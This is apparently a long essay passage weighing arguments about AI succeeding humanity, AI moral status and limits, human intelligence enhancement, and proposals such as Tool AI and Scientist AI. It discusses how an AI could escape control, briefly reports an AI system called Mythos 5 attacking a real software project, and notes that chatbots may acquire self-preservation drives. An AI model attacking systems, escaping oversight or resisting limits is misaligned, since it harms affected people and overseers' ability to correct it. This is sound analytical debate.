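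In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs will have roughly human values because developers will train them to fit into the human economy. An AI could fill a role in that economy without sharing human values, just as an actor can play a nurse for years without wanting to be one. Carlsmith also doubts that laws protecting people will keep working if AIs hold most of the hard power.

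Carlsmith accepts Hanson's forecast about human values but draws a different conclusion. If future humans would create a world that seemed worthless to us even after we fully understood it, anyone who cared about the future would have a reason to influence their values too. Hanson replies that we should be glad the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them. But almost any being is glad that its own values came about. If people brought about a future full of beings who wanted to maximize suffering, those beings would also be glad that nobody had interfered.

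Carlsmith prefers to ask whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, if they thought it over. Perhaps someone could have convinced Aristotle that slavery was wrong, and he would then have welcomed its abolition. Hanson can't easily give this answer, because he thinks competition and chance change values much more than reasoning does.

One of Hanson's readers sensibly distinguished futures that keep some of what we value from futures that keep none of it. A Stone Age hunter who visited the modern world would find most of it incomprehensible and might think that much of value had been lost. But he would still recognize families, love and beauty, so he could care about how things turned out. He would have no such reason to care about a world of spotless, empty houses maintained by machines with no other goal.

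### What competition could remove

In *Don't enslave digital minds*, Hanson argues that today's dominant culture is losing the ability to sustain itself. He predicts that world population will start to fall within a few decades and that innovation will then pause for a long time. He expects competition among AIs to help, because digital minds that were free to copy themselves and try different ways of living would face strong selection pressure, which would spread the ways that worked.

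Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) explains why the winners might have nothing valuable in them. Digital minds could copy themselves so quickly that their numbers would soon reach the limit of the available computers and energy. After that, a mind that used resources for anything unprofitable would leave fewer copies than its rivals. Suppose two kinds of digital worker start out equally common. One works all the time, while the other spends part of its time on music and friends and so leaves 10% fewer copies in each generation. Even if nobody attacks them, the music lovers fall to 11% of the population after 20 generations and 0.5% after 50.

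Humans have kept music and jokes through a long history of competition. Bostrom suggests that this is partly because such displays are hard to fake, so people can use them to attract mates and allies by showing that they are healthy or clever. Digital minds would not need such displays for this purpose if anyone could check their abilities directly, for example by inspecting their code.

Consciousness could disappear in a similar way. A digital mind might hand over its arithmetic to a specialized program, then its negotiating and eventually its planning, because each program did the job more cheaply. Each step could be a reasonable business decision, but if a collection of such programs were more efficient than a whole human-like mind, the mind would eventually have no work left. If consciousness requires that kind of mind, the result could be an economy that excelled at science and engineering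 but contained nobody whose welfare mattered.

Whether it would matter if AI took humanity's place depends on uncertain claims about consciousness. Alexander hopes that consciousness is basic to information processing, in which case anything intelligent enough to outcompete people would be at least as conscious as they are. Competition might then eliminate leisure, but the minds that remained would still have conscious experience. Even this milder outcome is a serious problem for anyone who assumes that whichever minds win the competition deserve to win it.

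Bostrom's remedy is a singleton, a single top-level authority, such as a world government, strong enough to restrain the most ruthless competitors. It could tax minds that only work, or reserve resources for those that also live well. Hanson doubts that governments can manage culture, and a bad singleton might be impossible to remove. Still, the possibility of a singleton weakens Moravec's case for indifference, because human and machine minds would end up in the same form only if competition went unrestrained. Limiting AI to human-level ability would not prevent this problem, because human-level minds that could copy themselves would compete in the same way.

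### Shiller's case for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that it would be good for AI to take humanity's place. Shiller assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds with any morally relevant trait, including consciousness, love and artistic insight, and to leave out human defects such as cruelty and the physical decline of old age. Given these assumptions, he thinks people should eventually let their species die out so that the Earth's resources can support artificial beings with much better lives.

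The main moral premise is Shiller's Future Beneficence Principle. Under this principle, people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations if they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who those generations are. The last clause addresses the non-identity problem. A policy such as burning less coal affects when people meet and have children, so different people are born. If the coal is burned instead, the people born into the hotter world can't complain that it made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed.

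Most people think it is wrong to ruin the future for a small gain now. Shiller argues that they must therefore judge a policy by how well off future people are overall, whoever those people turn out to be. If so, he sees no good reason why they should oppose lowering future well-being but not favour raising it. Human lives are far from ideal, and well-designed artificial beings could live much better ones with the same land and energy.

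Shiller does not propose to force anyone to accept this, and nobody would have to die early. Each human generation could simply be smaller than the last, with artificial companions for the people who remained. He leaves open whether replacement is a duty and says that people may have a right to choose what kind of children to have. He then answers three objections:

| Objection | Shiller's reply |
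|---|---|
| Struggle and imperfection give life depth | Designers could give artificial beings the kinds of imperfection that improve a life. It is unlikely that humans happen to have the best possible mixture. |
| Medicine and genetics could perfect humans instead | Starting from scratch is probably easier than repairing bodies that nobody designed, and even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. |
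| Humans add to the world's diversity | Artificial beings could be much more varied, and a small human population would be enough to preserve the species. |

The last reply undermines Shiller's conclusion. If a small human population is acceptable, the successors can have nearly all the resources without human extinction. Shulman and Bostrom make a similar point in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020). They imagine digital minds that get far more well-being than people from the same resources. Giving such minds 99.99% of everything would produce almost as much total well-being as giving them all of it. If digital minds made the world vastly richer, the remaining 0.01% could still make people very well off. Extinction would therefore gain very little by Shiller's own standard, and people would lose something most of them care about a great deal.

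Voluntary extinction would also be difficult. Hanson observes that the Amish population has long doubled every two decades. If one person in a million kept having children at that rate while everyone else stopped, those 8,000 people would have more than 8 billion descendants after 400 years. Humanity would die out only if almost nobody dissented or if someone overrode the dissenters, and Shiller rules out overriding them.

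Many parents would consider it a significant loss to have no children, even if artificial offspring replaced them. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that creating such beings could make human lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after ours. But people could also gain that meaning by having artificial heirs alongside human ones.

### What would make a successor worthy?

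Some supporters of succession want to choose the successor carefully. Daniel Faggella uses the term "worthy successor" for an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life. He says it must be conscious and able to keep developing new abilities and kinds of value. In *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, he interviews Hanson about a further condition, that the successor must be able to adapt and keep its civilization going.

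Alexander's conditions are closer to ordinary human concerns. In his optimistic story, robots with recognizable hopes and dreams colonize the galaxy, argue about politics and build monuments to the great robots of the past. In his pessimistic one, an unconscious AI kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He would be more willing to accept successors who were conscious, lived as distinct individuals and cared about art and philosophy. Some of these traits might not appear by default. An AI would study physics if that helped it reach its goal, whatever the goal was, but it might have no use for human music, which may be an accidental result of how the brain works.

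Yudkowsky and Soares, who also want superintelligence eventually, say they care about minds of every kind, whatever they run on. But they think most possible minds don't value variety or other minds' happiness. If people gave such an AI absolute power, it would prevent the diverse future that a tolerant person wants. Soares uses a parable to argue that complexity alone doesn't make a successor worthy. In it, an AI fills galaxy after galaxy with complicated puppet shows that no conscious being will ever watch.

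Faggella's and Alexander's conditions are reasonable, but nobody yet knows how to check the most important one, whether the AI is conscious. An AI that has learned from human writing can describe grief convincingly whether or not it feels anything. Shiller himself calls it "very reasonable" to doubt that we could ever know whether an artificial mind is conscious. Until someone finds a reliable test, these conditions are a reason to wait, because if people replaced themselves with beings that felt nothing, no one would be left to notice the mistake.

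### Is it prejudice to prefer people?

Page's insult implies that favouring humans is like racism. Matthew Barnett makes a more careful version of the charge in *The standard case for delaying AI*. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, could consistently favour delay because AIs might not be conscious or might cause great suffering. Barnett argues that the usual case for delay in the effective altruism movement rests on neither claim, but on the assumption that the survival of the human species matters more than other beings' well-being.

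Alexander responds by imagining a fleet of conscious, highly advanced aliens coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. He bets that even Page would want humanity to win. He thinks it would be strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out, and that the same applies to humanity. He argues that people keep their rights to life, liberty and property even when more impressive beings arrive.

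This establishes a right of self-defence, but it doesn't cover a peaceful succession like the one Shiller describes. To justify resisting that, people need to be entitled to some attachment to their own kind. Parents may spend more on their own child's education than on another child's, and few people would call this bigotry, but they may not steal the other child's books. Similarly, people may want human life to continue and devote resources to it, but they may not mistreat AIs that can suffer. It would be prejudice to deny that an AI's suffering matters merely because the AI is made of silicon.

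In his essays, Carlsmith looks for a position between fear of AI and deference to it. He recommends gentleness towards unfamiliar minds, but recalls Timothy Treadwell, who tried to live gently among wild bears until one ate him. Some differences are dangerous, and it isn't hateful to fear them. Every ethical system also has to distinguish between beings to explain why people may own a laptop but not a slave.

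Carlsmith worries equally about people who respond to danger by seeking ever more control. If only a mind with exactly the right values can be trusted with power, most other humans can't be trusted with it either. People with different values already live together by respecting boundaries, tolerating one another and sharing power. He thinks these practices can guide relations with AIs, though he doesn't think they guarantee a good future. One admirer of the series agreed that this would be nice but thought no workable plan of this kind exists for superintelligence. People may be unable to enforce boundaries against a much more capable agent.

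### Would a limit wrong the AIs?

If AIs have interests of their own, a human-level limit could harm them. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out that some digital minds may be sentient or have other grounds for moral or political status, but that human norms won't always suit them. Voting is one example. By the earlier estimate, OpenAI's Abilene data centre could run about 20 million copies of a coding agent. If each copy had a vote, their owner could control more votes than there are voters in Australia.

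In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, Barnett argues that future AIs will quite likely be moral patients, beings whose welfare matters for its own sake. Barnett concludes that denying them the freedom to pursue their own goals requires a specific ethical reason. Hanson thinks keeping digital minds servile, and their cultures close to ours, looks a lot like slavery.

It seems odd to hold one mind back because others aren't ready for it. A school would be unfair to forbid a gifted girl to read ahead until her classmates caught up, even if her success made them feel inferior. If the only purpose of limiting AI is to protect people's sense of importance, an AI that wanted to learn could reasonably object that the limit is unfair too.

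Danger is a better reason to limit a conscious AI. Mary Mallon, a cook in New York, carried typhoid without feeling ill and infected dozens of people. The city confined her for a total of about 26 years. Authorities may quarantine people who have done nothing wrong, but they should look for less restrictive methods and release people who turn out to be harmless. If a limit on a conscious AI is treated like a quarantine, it would need regular review, and the developers would have a duty to find out whether the AI was dangerous.

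Most limits wouldn't apply to an existing mind. If developers never build a superhuman AI, they may have missed a chance to do good, on Shiller's principle, but they can't have harmed an AI that never existed. Carlsmith illustrates the difference between choosing which mind to create and changing an existing one with a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only to make paperclips. Someone who diverts the boulder to another button, which creates the duty-loving Bill, has not brainwashed Sally.

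Carlsmith warns that current AI training is less clear-cut than this, because developers don't create a mind from scratch in a single step. They repeatedly adjust a model that already exists, so a change late in training may be more like altering Sally than creating Bill. Whether an AI has a complaint therefore depends on how and when developers apply the limit:

| What developers do | Who could complain |
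|---|---|
| Decide not to train a more capable AI | No AI, because the greater mind doesn't exist |
| Leave some material out of the data before training starts | Probably no AI, for the same reason |
| Stop training partway | The partly trained model, if it is conscious and wants to continue |
| Make a finished model unlearn an ability | The model, much as a person might object to brain surgery |
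| Refuse to upgrade a finished model | The model, if it wants to improve and would be safe |

The last two cases would be serious wrongs if the model were a person, but the harm to an AI could be smaller, partly because developers can store a copy of the original before they change it and restore or upgrade it later. A woman quarantined for twenty years never gets those years back, whereas a stored AI might experience no delay. This makes a temporary limit much easier to justify than a permanent one.

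Developers might also avoid complaints by training an AI not to want more ability. One of Hanson's readers imagines a person who, for natural reasons, wants nothing more than to clean houses for almost no pay. Letting that person do so isn't slavery, and stopping them might be cruel, but the reader is less sure that it would be right to create such a person on purpose. The same doubt applies to an AI trained to be content with its limits, because we can't conclude from its contentment that its developers treated it fairly.

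## Could people be made smarter instead of building separate superhuman agents?

The main case for enhancing people is that intelligence would grow in beings who already have human values and a place in human society. A doctor who became much smarter over ten years would still have her patients, her children and her conscience, and her friends would probably notice if she changed for the worse. By contrast, when a new AI behaves well, its developers can't tell whether it shares their values or has only learned what they like to see. Enhancement would also let people keep doing the work that matters, such as curing Alzheimer's disease, instead of watching AI do it.

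Yudkowsky's picture of a good future includes people becoming smarter. In *Amputation of Destiny*, he finds it strange that the citizens of the Culture live for four hundred years without getting any smarter. He thinks they ought to grow into Minds at a "eudaimonic rate", meaning a pace that is good for the person growing.

### Why brains are hard to improve

Yudkowsky doesn't expect making people smarter to be easy. In January 2009 he warned that each part of the brain works properly only if the parts around it work as they do now. One of his examples was Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that leaves the back of the brain smaller than usual but not the frontal lobes. People with the syndrome tend to talk fluently and trust strangers, but have great trouble with shapes and arithmetic. On one theory, this is because signals from the frontal lobes have too much influence over a weakened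 brain. Enlarging the frontal lobes to make people cleverer might upset the balance in the same way.

Severe mental illness can also result from chemical changes so slight that researchers have trouble finding them. The first alteration to a brain might work and the fifth might cause psychosis, because the earlier ones had used up the brain's tolerance for change. Yudkowsky also worried that a person's goals might shift too gradually for the person to notice.

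If greater intelligence were easy and harmless, evolution would probably have produced it already. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) discusses this principle, called Algernon's law. The law has exceptions, because evolution favoured people who left many descendants, whether or not they were good at philosophy. Babies' heads also had to be small enough for birth, and brains had to run on the energy a hunter's food supply could provide. Caesarean sections and plentiful food have relaxed both limits.

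Very intelligent people show that a human brain can work much better than average without breaking down. Yudkowsky's warning therefore applies less to choosing among natural genetic variants than to enlarging part of a brain or rewriting a simulated one.

### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is the only one of these routes that parents can already pay for. A clinic fertilizes several eggs and takes a few cells from each embryo. A company then adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to get a polygenic score, which predicts a trait such as height or intelligence. The parents choose which embryo to implant, and nobody alters its DNA. *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) describes one such company, Herasight, which screens for IQ and longevity as well as disease.

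A rival company, Nucleus Genomics, released a new model in September 2026. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), Nucleus expects a gap of 14.3 IQ points between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. But parents who skipped the test would get an average embryo, so the company's figures give a gain of about 7 points from choosing the best of ten. The gain is about 5 points with five embryos, a typical number for one cycle of treatment.

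These gains follow from a standard formula:

gain = i × r × s

Here i is how many standard deviations the top-scoring embryo should be above the embryos' average (1.54 for ten embryos), r is the correlation between score and IQ among siblings, and s is the standard deviation of IQ among siblings (about 10.6 points). Nucleus says its score accounts for 19% of the variance in IQ between siblings, so r is √0.19, or about 0.44. The gain from ten embryos is then 1.54 × 0.44 × 10.6, or about 7 points.

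| Embryos to choose from | Gain with Nucleus's claimed accuracy | Gain if the score captured all common genetic variation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 points | 3.3 points |
| 5 | 5.4 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 11.6 | 14.7 |
| 1,000 | 15.0 | 19.0 |

The last column uses the company's estimate that its score already captures 62% of the common genetic variance. Improving the score alone therefore can't add much. The 9-point ceiling for ten embryos agrees with *Embryo selection*, an older analysis by the writer Gwern Branwen. Larger gains would require far more embryos than any patient has.

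The company's figures may be too high. Researchers estimated in 2019 that selection would add about 2.5 points, and *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* (2021) repeats that estimate. Nucleus tested its score on a single verbal and numerical reasoning test taken by about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry, so the score may work less well for other families.

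A score can also include effects of upbringing that look genetic. As Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains, early studies picked up genes that were just common in well-off families, which is why companies need to test their scores on siblings. The historian Emily Merchant, quoted by UC Davis, says the latest score for educational attainment accounts for about 15% of the variance among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings. It accounts for almost none among people of colour. Selection may also have side effects, because genes that influence one trait often influence others, as *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* points out.

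Even at the claimed accuracy, a score would pick the brighter of two embryos only about 64% of the time. In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine advised doctors not to use polygenic screening yet. In September 2026, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can accurately identify the brightest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal.

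A 7-point IQ gain is smaller than the typical gap between siblings, which is about 12 points, but it could matter if millions of parents chose it. Small shifts in an average have large effects at the extremes, so IQs above 145 would be about four times as common among these children. So far there are only hundreds of such children worldwide, according to City News Service's *Super babies?*, and the oldest were about five in 2025.

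### Editing genes and selecting many times

Benson-Tilsen wants a far larger increase, to seven standard deviations (105 IQ points) above the average. About one person in a trillion would reach that level by chance, and only about 100 billion people have ever lived. Benson-Tilsen compares the routes in a table but calls its figures "made-up numbers", so the reasoning about each route is better evidence than the table.

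The preferred route is to make a cell with many favourable variants and grow a child from it. Scientists might edit a stem cell's DNA, assemble chromosomes from several people, or repeatedly produce and select new combinations of genes in a laboratory, with no births in between. Benson-Tilsen estimates that the last method could raise a polygenic score by more than ten standard deviations in a few months for roughly $100,000, if biologists learn how to do it.

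Existing genetic scores account for a little over a ninth of the variance in IQ, so their correlation with IQ is about one third. Raising a person's score by ten standard deviations would therefore raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. That would take an average person less than halfway to the goal. If the score lost as much accuracy when comparing siblings as the score for educational attainment does, the gain would be only about 30 points. The calculation also assumes that the effects of variants would keep adding up in combinations no human has ever had. *Moral reasons to edit the human genome* considers enhancement within the present human range theoretically possible but enhancement beyond it much less feasible.

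The main obstacle is the cell's epigenetic state, the chemical marks that determine which genes it uses. Eggs and sperm normally acquire the right marks as they develop, and scientists don't fully understand how to reproduce those marks in a laboratory. Conception, a start-up backed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is working on the related problem of turning blood cells into eggs.

Editing an adult's brain cells would avoid waiting for a child to grow up. But many cells would not receive the edits, the editing tools damage DNA, and much of the brain's development is already over. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic estimate of the maximum gain is two or three standard deviations.

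### Connecting brains to machines and to each other

A brain–computer interface uses electrodes to read signals from neurons, send signals to them, or both. In January 2024, the company Neuralink gave its first implant to a paralysed man, who used its 1,024 electrodes to move a computer cursor by thought. This restored an ability he had lost. An implant that improved his reasoning would be much harder to build, because programmers don't know how a computer should change a brain's signals to make the person think better.

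Benson-Tilsen is more hopeful about connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue, since neurons can already use one another's signals. An implant might link distant parts of one brain, or link two people so that they could share thoughts faster than they can speak. Benson-Tilsen guesses that a major improvement within one brain would need over a million connections, while implants had fewer than 10,000 in 2024. If that number doubled every three years, it would reach a million in about 20 years. Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from, so surgeons couldn't safely use them in such numbers.

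One reader of the overview, who had researched enhancement for several years, thought it underrated interfaces with computers. Another reader suggested giving people perfect arithmetic and instant recall of any fact. Phones already provide most of this, and they have made people better informed but not much better at philosophy. A faster connection might still help a surgeon during an operation, but it would improve her knowledge more than her judgement.

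### Copying a brain into a computer

Whole-brain emulation would require scientists to scan a brain in enough detail to simulate it, work out how each part changes over time, and run the simulation on a computer. They could then look for ways to improve the simulated brain. In 2024, the FlyWire project published a map of all of the about 140,000 neurons in an adult fruit fly's brain, but a human brain has around 600,000 times as many.

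Emulating a brain also takes more than a map of it. Benson-Tilsen says that scientists understand fairly well what neurons do in less than a second, but not the processes lasting more than about five seconds that thinking and learning depend on. A simulation without them might respond to a flash of light but be unable to follow a conversation. One reader thought emulation was closer than the overview suggests, because the odds on the prediction market Manifold were 48% by 2039. Another replied that such markets are weak evidence about anything more than a year away.

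A working emulation of a person's brain would have a known history, which no new AI has. If it were a copy of a trusted judge, people would know how she had treated defendants for thirty years. But the parts of the brain most involved in emotion and motivation are especially varied and hard to model, and engineers might fill the gaps with whatever made the simulation run. The emulation could then have the judge's memories and manner without her concern for other people.

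Even a perfect copy of a person's brain would raise many of the same worries as an AI. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a person would live through a year in under nine hours. If the upper estimate of the brain's computing power is right, OpenAI's Abilene data centre could run about 20,000 copies at human speed. Like copies of an AI, they might be poor at checking one another, and whoever owned the computers could delete the ones that disobeyed. A limit on AI that exempted emulations would therefore leave a large gap.

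Partial success could also be dangerous. If researchers found out how the brain learns from so few examples, AI developers could use the discovery without copying anyone's brain.

### Would anyone be ready in time?

A child conceived today could start a research career at age 20 to 25, between about 2047 and 2052. Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, when the child would be a toddler. Erdil's median date for the automation of all work is later, in 2040, but the child would still be only about 13.

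Stronger genetic methods would take longer. In the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), Benson-Tilsen guesses that they could be technically ready in five to ten years with perhaps $200 million to $1 billion of funding. The first enhanced researchers would then start work in the 2050s or early 2060s. A reader's rough guess was that even a gain of 20 or 30 IQ points would take about 50 years, because doctors would want to see one lightly modified generation grow up safely before trying anything bolder.

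Supporters reply that nobody knows when AI will overtake people. If the chance were 5% each year, there would be a 28% chance that it hadn't happened after 25 years. At 10% a year, there would be a 7% chance. *New cause area* (2026) argues that enhancement is worth working on even if AI will probably come soon, because having a solution in 40 years instead of 50 would still cut the risk by about a percentage point. That is the chance, at 10% a year, that AI would overtake people between years 40 and 50. The estimate assumes that enhanced people would solve the problem, and that the yearly chance doesn't rise as AI helps to build its successors.

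The post also says that the main hope, if AI is close, is a pause or slowdown. Enhancement and a human-level limit on AI could therefore complement each other. Genetic enhancement is too slow to compete with AI unless something holds AI back for decades. A limit could provide that time, and enhancement could give people a reason to accept the limit, since they would not be giving up greater intelligence for ever. AI below the limit could also help with the biology, but children would still take just as long to grow up.

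### Would smarter people make AI safer?

In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen argues that enhancing human intelligence would reduce the danger from AI. One argument is Bostrom's reversal test. Few people think that making everyone less intelligent would make humanity safer, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the safest, so more intelligence would probably help. A second argument is that good outcomes tend to need more understanding than bad ones, as curing a patient by surgery takes more knowledge than wounding her. That understanding matters for superhuman AI because humanity may get only one attempt at building it safely.

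Enhancement might also weaken the motive for building such an AI. If thousands of brilliant people were making progress against cancer and ageing, voters would have less reason to accept the risk of building it to get the same cures. And if nearly all researchers who were obviously more able than today's AI developers called the work reckless, the developers would find it harder to dismiss them as ignorant.

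In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen collects the arguments on the other side, without accepting all of them:

- Enhanced people might speed up AI research more than they speed up safety. AI research offers money, puzzles and many experiments that people can run at the same time, while regulation depends on persuading voters and negotiating treaties, which cleverness speeds up less.
- They might be more capable without being wiser. A three-year-old with an adult's strength would be dangerous unless he also gained an adult's self-control.
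- A government willing to force enhancement on families might also force the children to work on weapons or AI. A rival that feared falling behind might hurry its own AI projects.
- The earliest enhanced people might form a close group, share the same mistakes and persuade everyone else to trust them too much.

The reversal test doesn't fully answer these worries. Schools, courts and regulators have adapted to people as they are, so a rapid change in either direction might disrupt them even if a slow one would help. It is also doubtful that intelligence makes people worry about AI. One reader pointed out that millions of people have IQs above 145 and almost none of them work on the problem. The reader thought the main question was how good people's strategic judgement would be after enhancement. Benson-Tilsen was still thinking it through, but guessed that the answer would favour enhancement,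 along with ways to improve other traits, such as good parenting.

Most of the arguments about AI research would matter less if a limit on AI were already in force. More basic research would still be a problem, because theorists can do it on ordinary computers and regulators are unlikely to find it. Institutions would have time to adapt if human intelligence rose by a few IQ points per generation, but not if a cohort of geniuses appeared suddenly.

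Unequal access would remain a problem even if AI posed no danger. City News Service puts the cost of a full cycle of embryo sequencing, scoring and selection at between $50,000 and $200,000, though Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* reports that Nucleus charged $5,999 for its own service in 2025. A poor child can sometimes win a scholarship to the kind of school rich parents pay for, but she could not get different genes later, and her own children might start further behind. Benson-Tilsen assumes that any method would eventually be open to everyone and sees strong moral reasons to make it so. Public funding could make embryo selection available to everyone, as it has for other fertility treatment in some countries, but it would be less likely to cover a million-electrode implant.

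Free access would put pressure on parents even if no law required enhancement. Those who disliked the idea might choose it anyway for fear that their child would otherwise never get a good job. Unlike an adult who chooses an implant, an embryo can't consent.

### The first person to race ahead

Yudkowsky wants living people to remain the main characters in their own history. A reader of *Amputation of Destiny* objected that growing into Minds would not achieve this. Among billions of people, at least one would want to grow as fast as possible, and everyone else would then live in the shadow of a superhuman being who happened to have been human once.

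Yudkowsky replied that this is a coordination problem, because people may have to grow faster than they would like just to keep up with their neighbours. An authority over everybody could keep the fastest growers apart from other people. It could also slow their experience of time so that they gained no more ability per calendar year than anyone else. Someone could still become a Mind within a year of their own life, but a century might pass outside.

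A later reader doubted this would work. People would care very much about how fast they were running, and people at different speeds would find it hard to live together. Some would always be the most capable, and others would resent knowing they could never catch up. If the authority instead raised everybody to the same level, hardly anyone could stand out.

The resentment may be tolerable, since most people already know they will never be the best at anything. The authority is a bigger problem. To stop the most ambitious people from improving themselves, it would need to understand minds better than they did, and it could easily become the overshadowing superior that Yudkowsky wanted to avoid. It might be less intrusive if it only enforced a few rules that people had chosen, but people would still need a way to check it.

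The objection is more serious for some routes than for others. Nobody can get far ahead quickly through embryo selection, because each step takes a generation and the gain is smaller than many ordinary differences between people. An emulation that can improve itself might surpass everyone within a month. Pettit's account of freedom applies to it as much as to an AI, since people who depend on a kind emulation's goodwill are still under its power. Its human past would be some reason to expect kindness but wouldn't guarantee it, since many humans have been tyrants.

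### When is an enhanced person someone else?

A woman of fifty may have few of the beliefs or abilities she had at five, but people still consider her the same person. She changed gradually, kept many of her memories and had some say in what she became. Yudkowsky thinks that making someone a hundred times as intelligent in one step would amount to replacing them. The same increase over several centuries might not, if the person understood and wanted each change before it happened. Their approval afterwards would prove little, since a man who removed his own capacity for pity, for example, would probably not miss it.

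Embryo selection is unusual because it doesn't make any particular person smarter. Parents who choose one embryo over another have a different child, who is as much their descendant as the other would have been.

Whether an enhanced being is still the same person is also a separate question from whether others can hold it to account:

| Case | Is it still the same person? | Could other people check or stop it? |
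|---|---|---|
| An implant supplies facts and calculations, and its owner decides what to do | Yes | Yes, as with anyone else |
| An implant connects its owner to an AI whose advice she always follows | Yes, but the AI may be making the decisions | Only if they can check the AI |
| An emulation runs at normal speed in a single copy | Philosophers disagree | Probably, if they control the computer |
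| An emulation has redesigned itself many times and thinks a thousand times faster | Probably not | Probably not |

A human-level limit meant for safety should follow the last column. An emulation might be the same person in every way that matters to her family and still run too fast, and in too many copies, for anyone to control. For people who care about succession, the middle column matters more, along with what the being still has in common with humanity. *Technology will destroy human nature* points out that people still tell stories, enjoy company and live as distinct individuals, although much else about their lives has changed. A mind that had merged with thousands of copies of itself might remember being a girl in Leeds but no longer do any of these things.

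Language models have a different connection to humanity because they learned most of what they know from human writing. Hanson would count them as descendants because they inherit human culture. But a model trained on millions of writers doesn't continue any of their lives in the way an enhanced human continues the life of a particular person or family. It can imitate an honest person or a swindler, depending on the request and how developers trained it afterwards. Learning from people also doesn't guarantee that it will act on their values. Mythos 5 attacked a real software project even though it had learned from a great deal of human writing about right and wrong.

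An AI trained on one woman's letters, diaries and recorded conversations would be closer to a version of her. It might predict her opinions better than her husband could. But it would have learned only from what she wrote or said, and many different minds could have produced the same words. An emulation would copy the brain that produced them, which gives us more reason to regard it as her but also makes it much harder to build.

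## Can the benefits be had without a superhuman agent in charge?

Enhancing people would take decades, which is too long for anyone who has cancer now. Several writers think AI could provide cures much sooner without taking charge of human affairs. Their proposals let an AI be superhuman in some ways but leave out something else:

| Proposal | What the AI may do better than people | What its designers leave out |
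|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Any task, if the AI is narrow or people direct it | The combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence |
| Scientist AI | Explain and predict | Goals, and the power to act |
| Humanist superintelligence | Solve problems in chosen fields, such as medicine | Unlimited scope and high autonomy |
| Non-person optimizer | Almost everything | Consciousness, and the final say about humanity's future |
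| AI Nanny | Keep order and control dangerous technology | Rapid self-improvement, and permanent power |

### Tool AI

Aguirre has few worries about an AI with only one of the three properties. For example, an auction-bidding program is autonomous but can only bid, and AlphaGo is superhuman only at Go. He would also permit, with much more care, systems that have two, such as a brilliant general "oracle" that answers questions but takes no action. He would forbid systems with all three. A human-level limit on each separate task would ban AlphaGo, so Tool AI is the more permissive rule.

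Narrow tools can be very useful in science. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. Developers could also combine several tools to do a broad job, as long as people could follow what the tools passed to each other.

Aguirre wants a guarantee for any tool that acts on its own, meaning a number for the probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. But *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no program can correctly judge the safety of every agent. Suppose a program labels any agent safe or unsafe. Someone can write an agent that runs this program on itself, then behaves dangerously if the label is "safe" and harmlessly if it is "unsafe",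 so the label is wrong either way. Engineers can still prove things about a particular tool that they designed to be easy to check, and a regulator could reject every tool that lacks such a proof.

Tool AI's weakest point is that the three properties are hard to separate. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that improving one tends to improve the others, and that a very general and capable AI may be easy to make autonomous. He suggests training such an AI to plan badly, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do, but a doctor with a dying patient would want those questions answered.

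### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, wants to build an AI that understands the world without trying to change it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI could escape human control only if it had intelligence, goals and the means to act. Their Scientist AI would have the intelligence but no goals, and its only action would be to answer questions with probabilities. One part would produce theories that explain the data, and another would average the theories' predictions. If two equally good theories put the chance that a drug damages the heart at 40% and 0%, the answer would be 20%.

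Chatbots first learn to predict what people would write, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. A Scientist AI would instead learn to explain why people wrote what they did. For example, its training data would record that a salesman claimed a pill cures cancer, and the AI would have to estimate whether the pill works. Developers would also never reward it for what happened after people acted on its answers. This rule is meant to remove any incentive to slant those answers, such as a forecaster would have if they earned a bonus when one candidate won.

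Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If all possible predictors are grouped by how well they fit the data, R is the highest share of dangerous ones in any group before training. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the risk would be at most one in a million. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured R or C. The paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm would take many false answers that support one another, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards harm. A sceptic could reply that one hidden flaw might produce all the false answers at once. The paper predicts that such flaws are rare too, but experiments would have to confirm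 this.

The proof covers only goals that arise inside the predictor. It doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents built from the predictor, and the paper doesn't supply a finished method for labelling the data. Money is another problem. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, had raised about $35 million by spring 2026, according to *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), while a model as large as the leading ones would cost billions.

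### Humanist superintelligence

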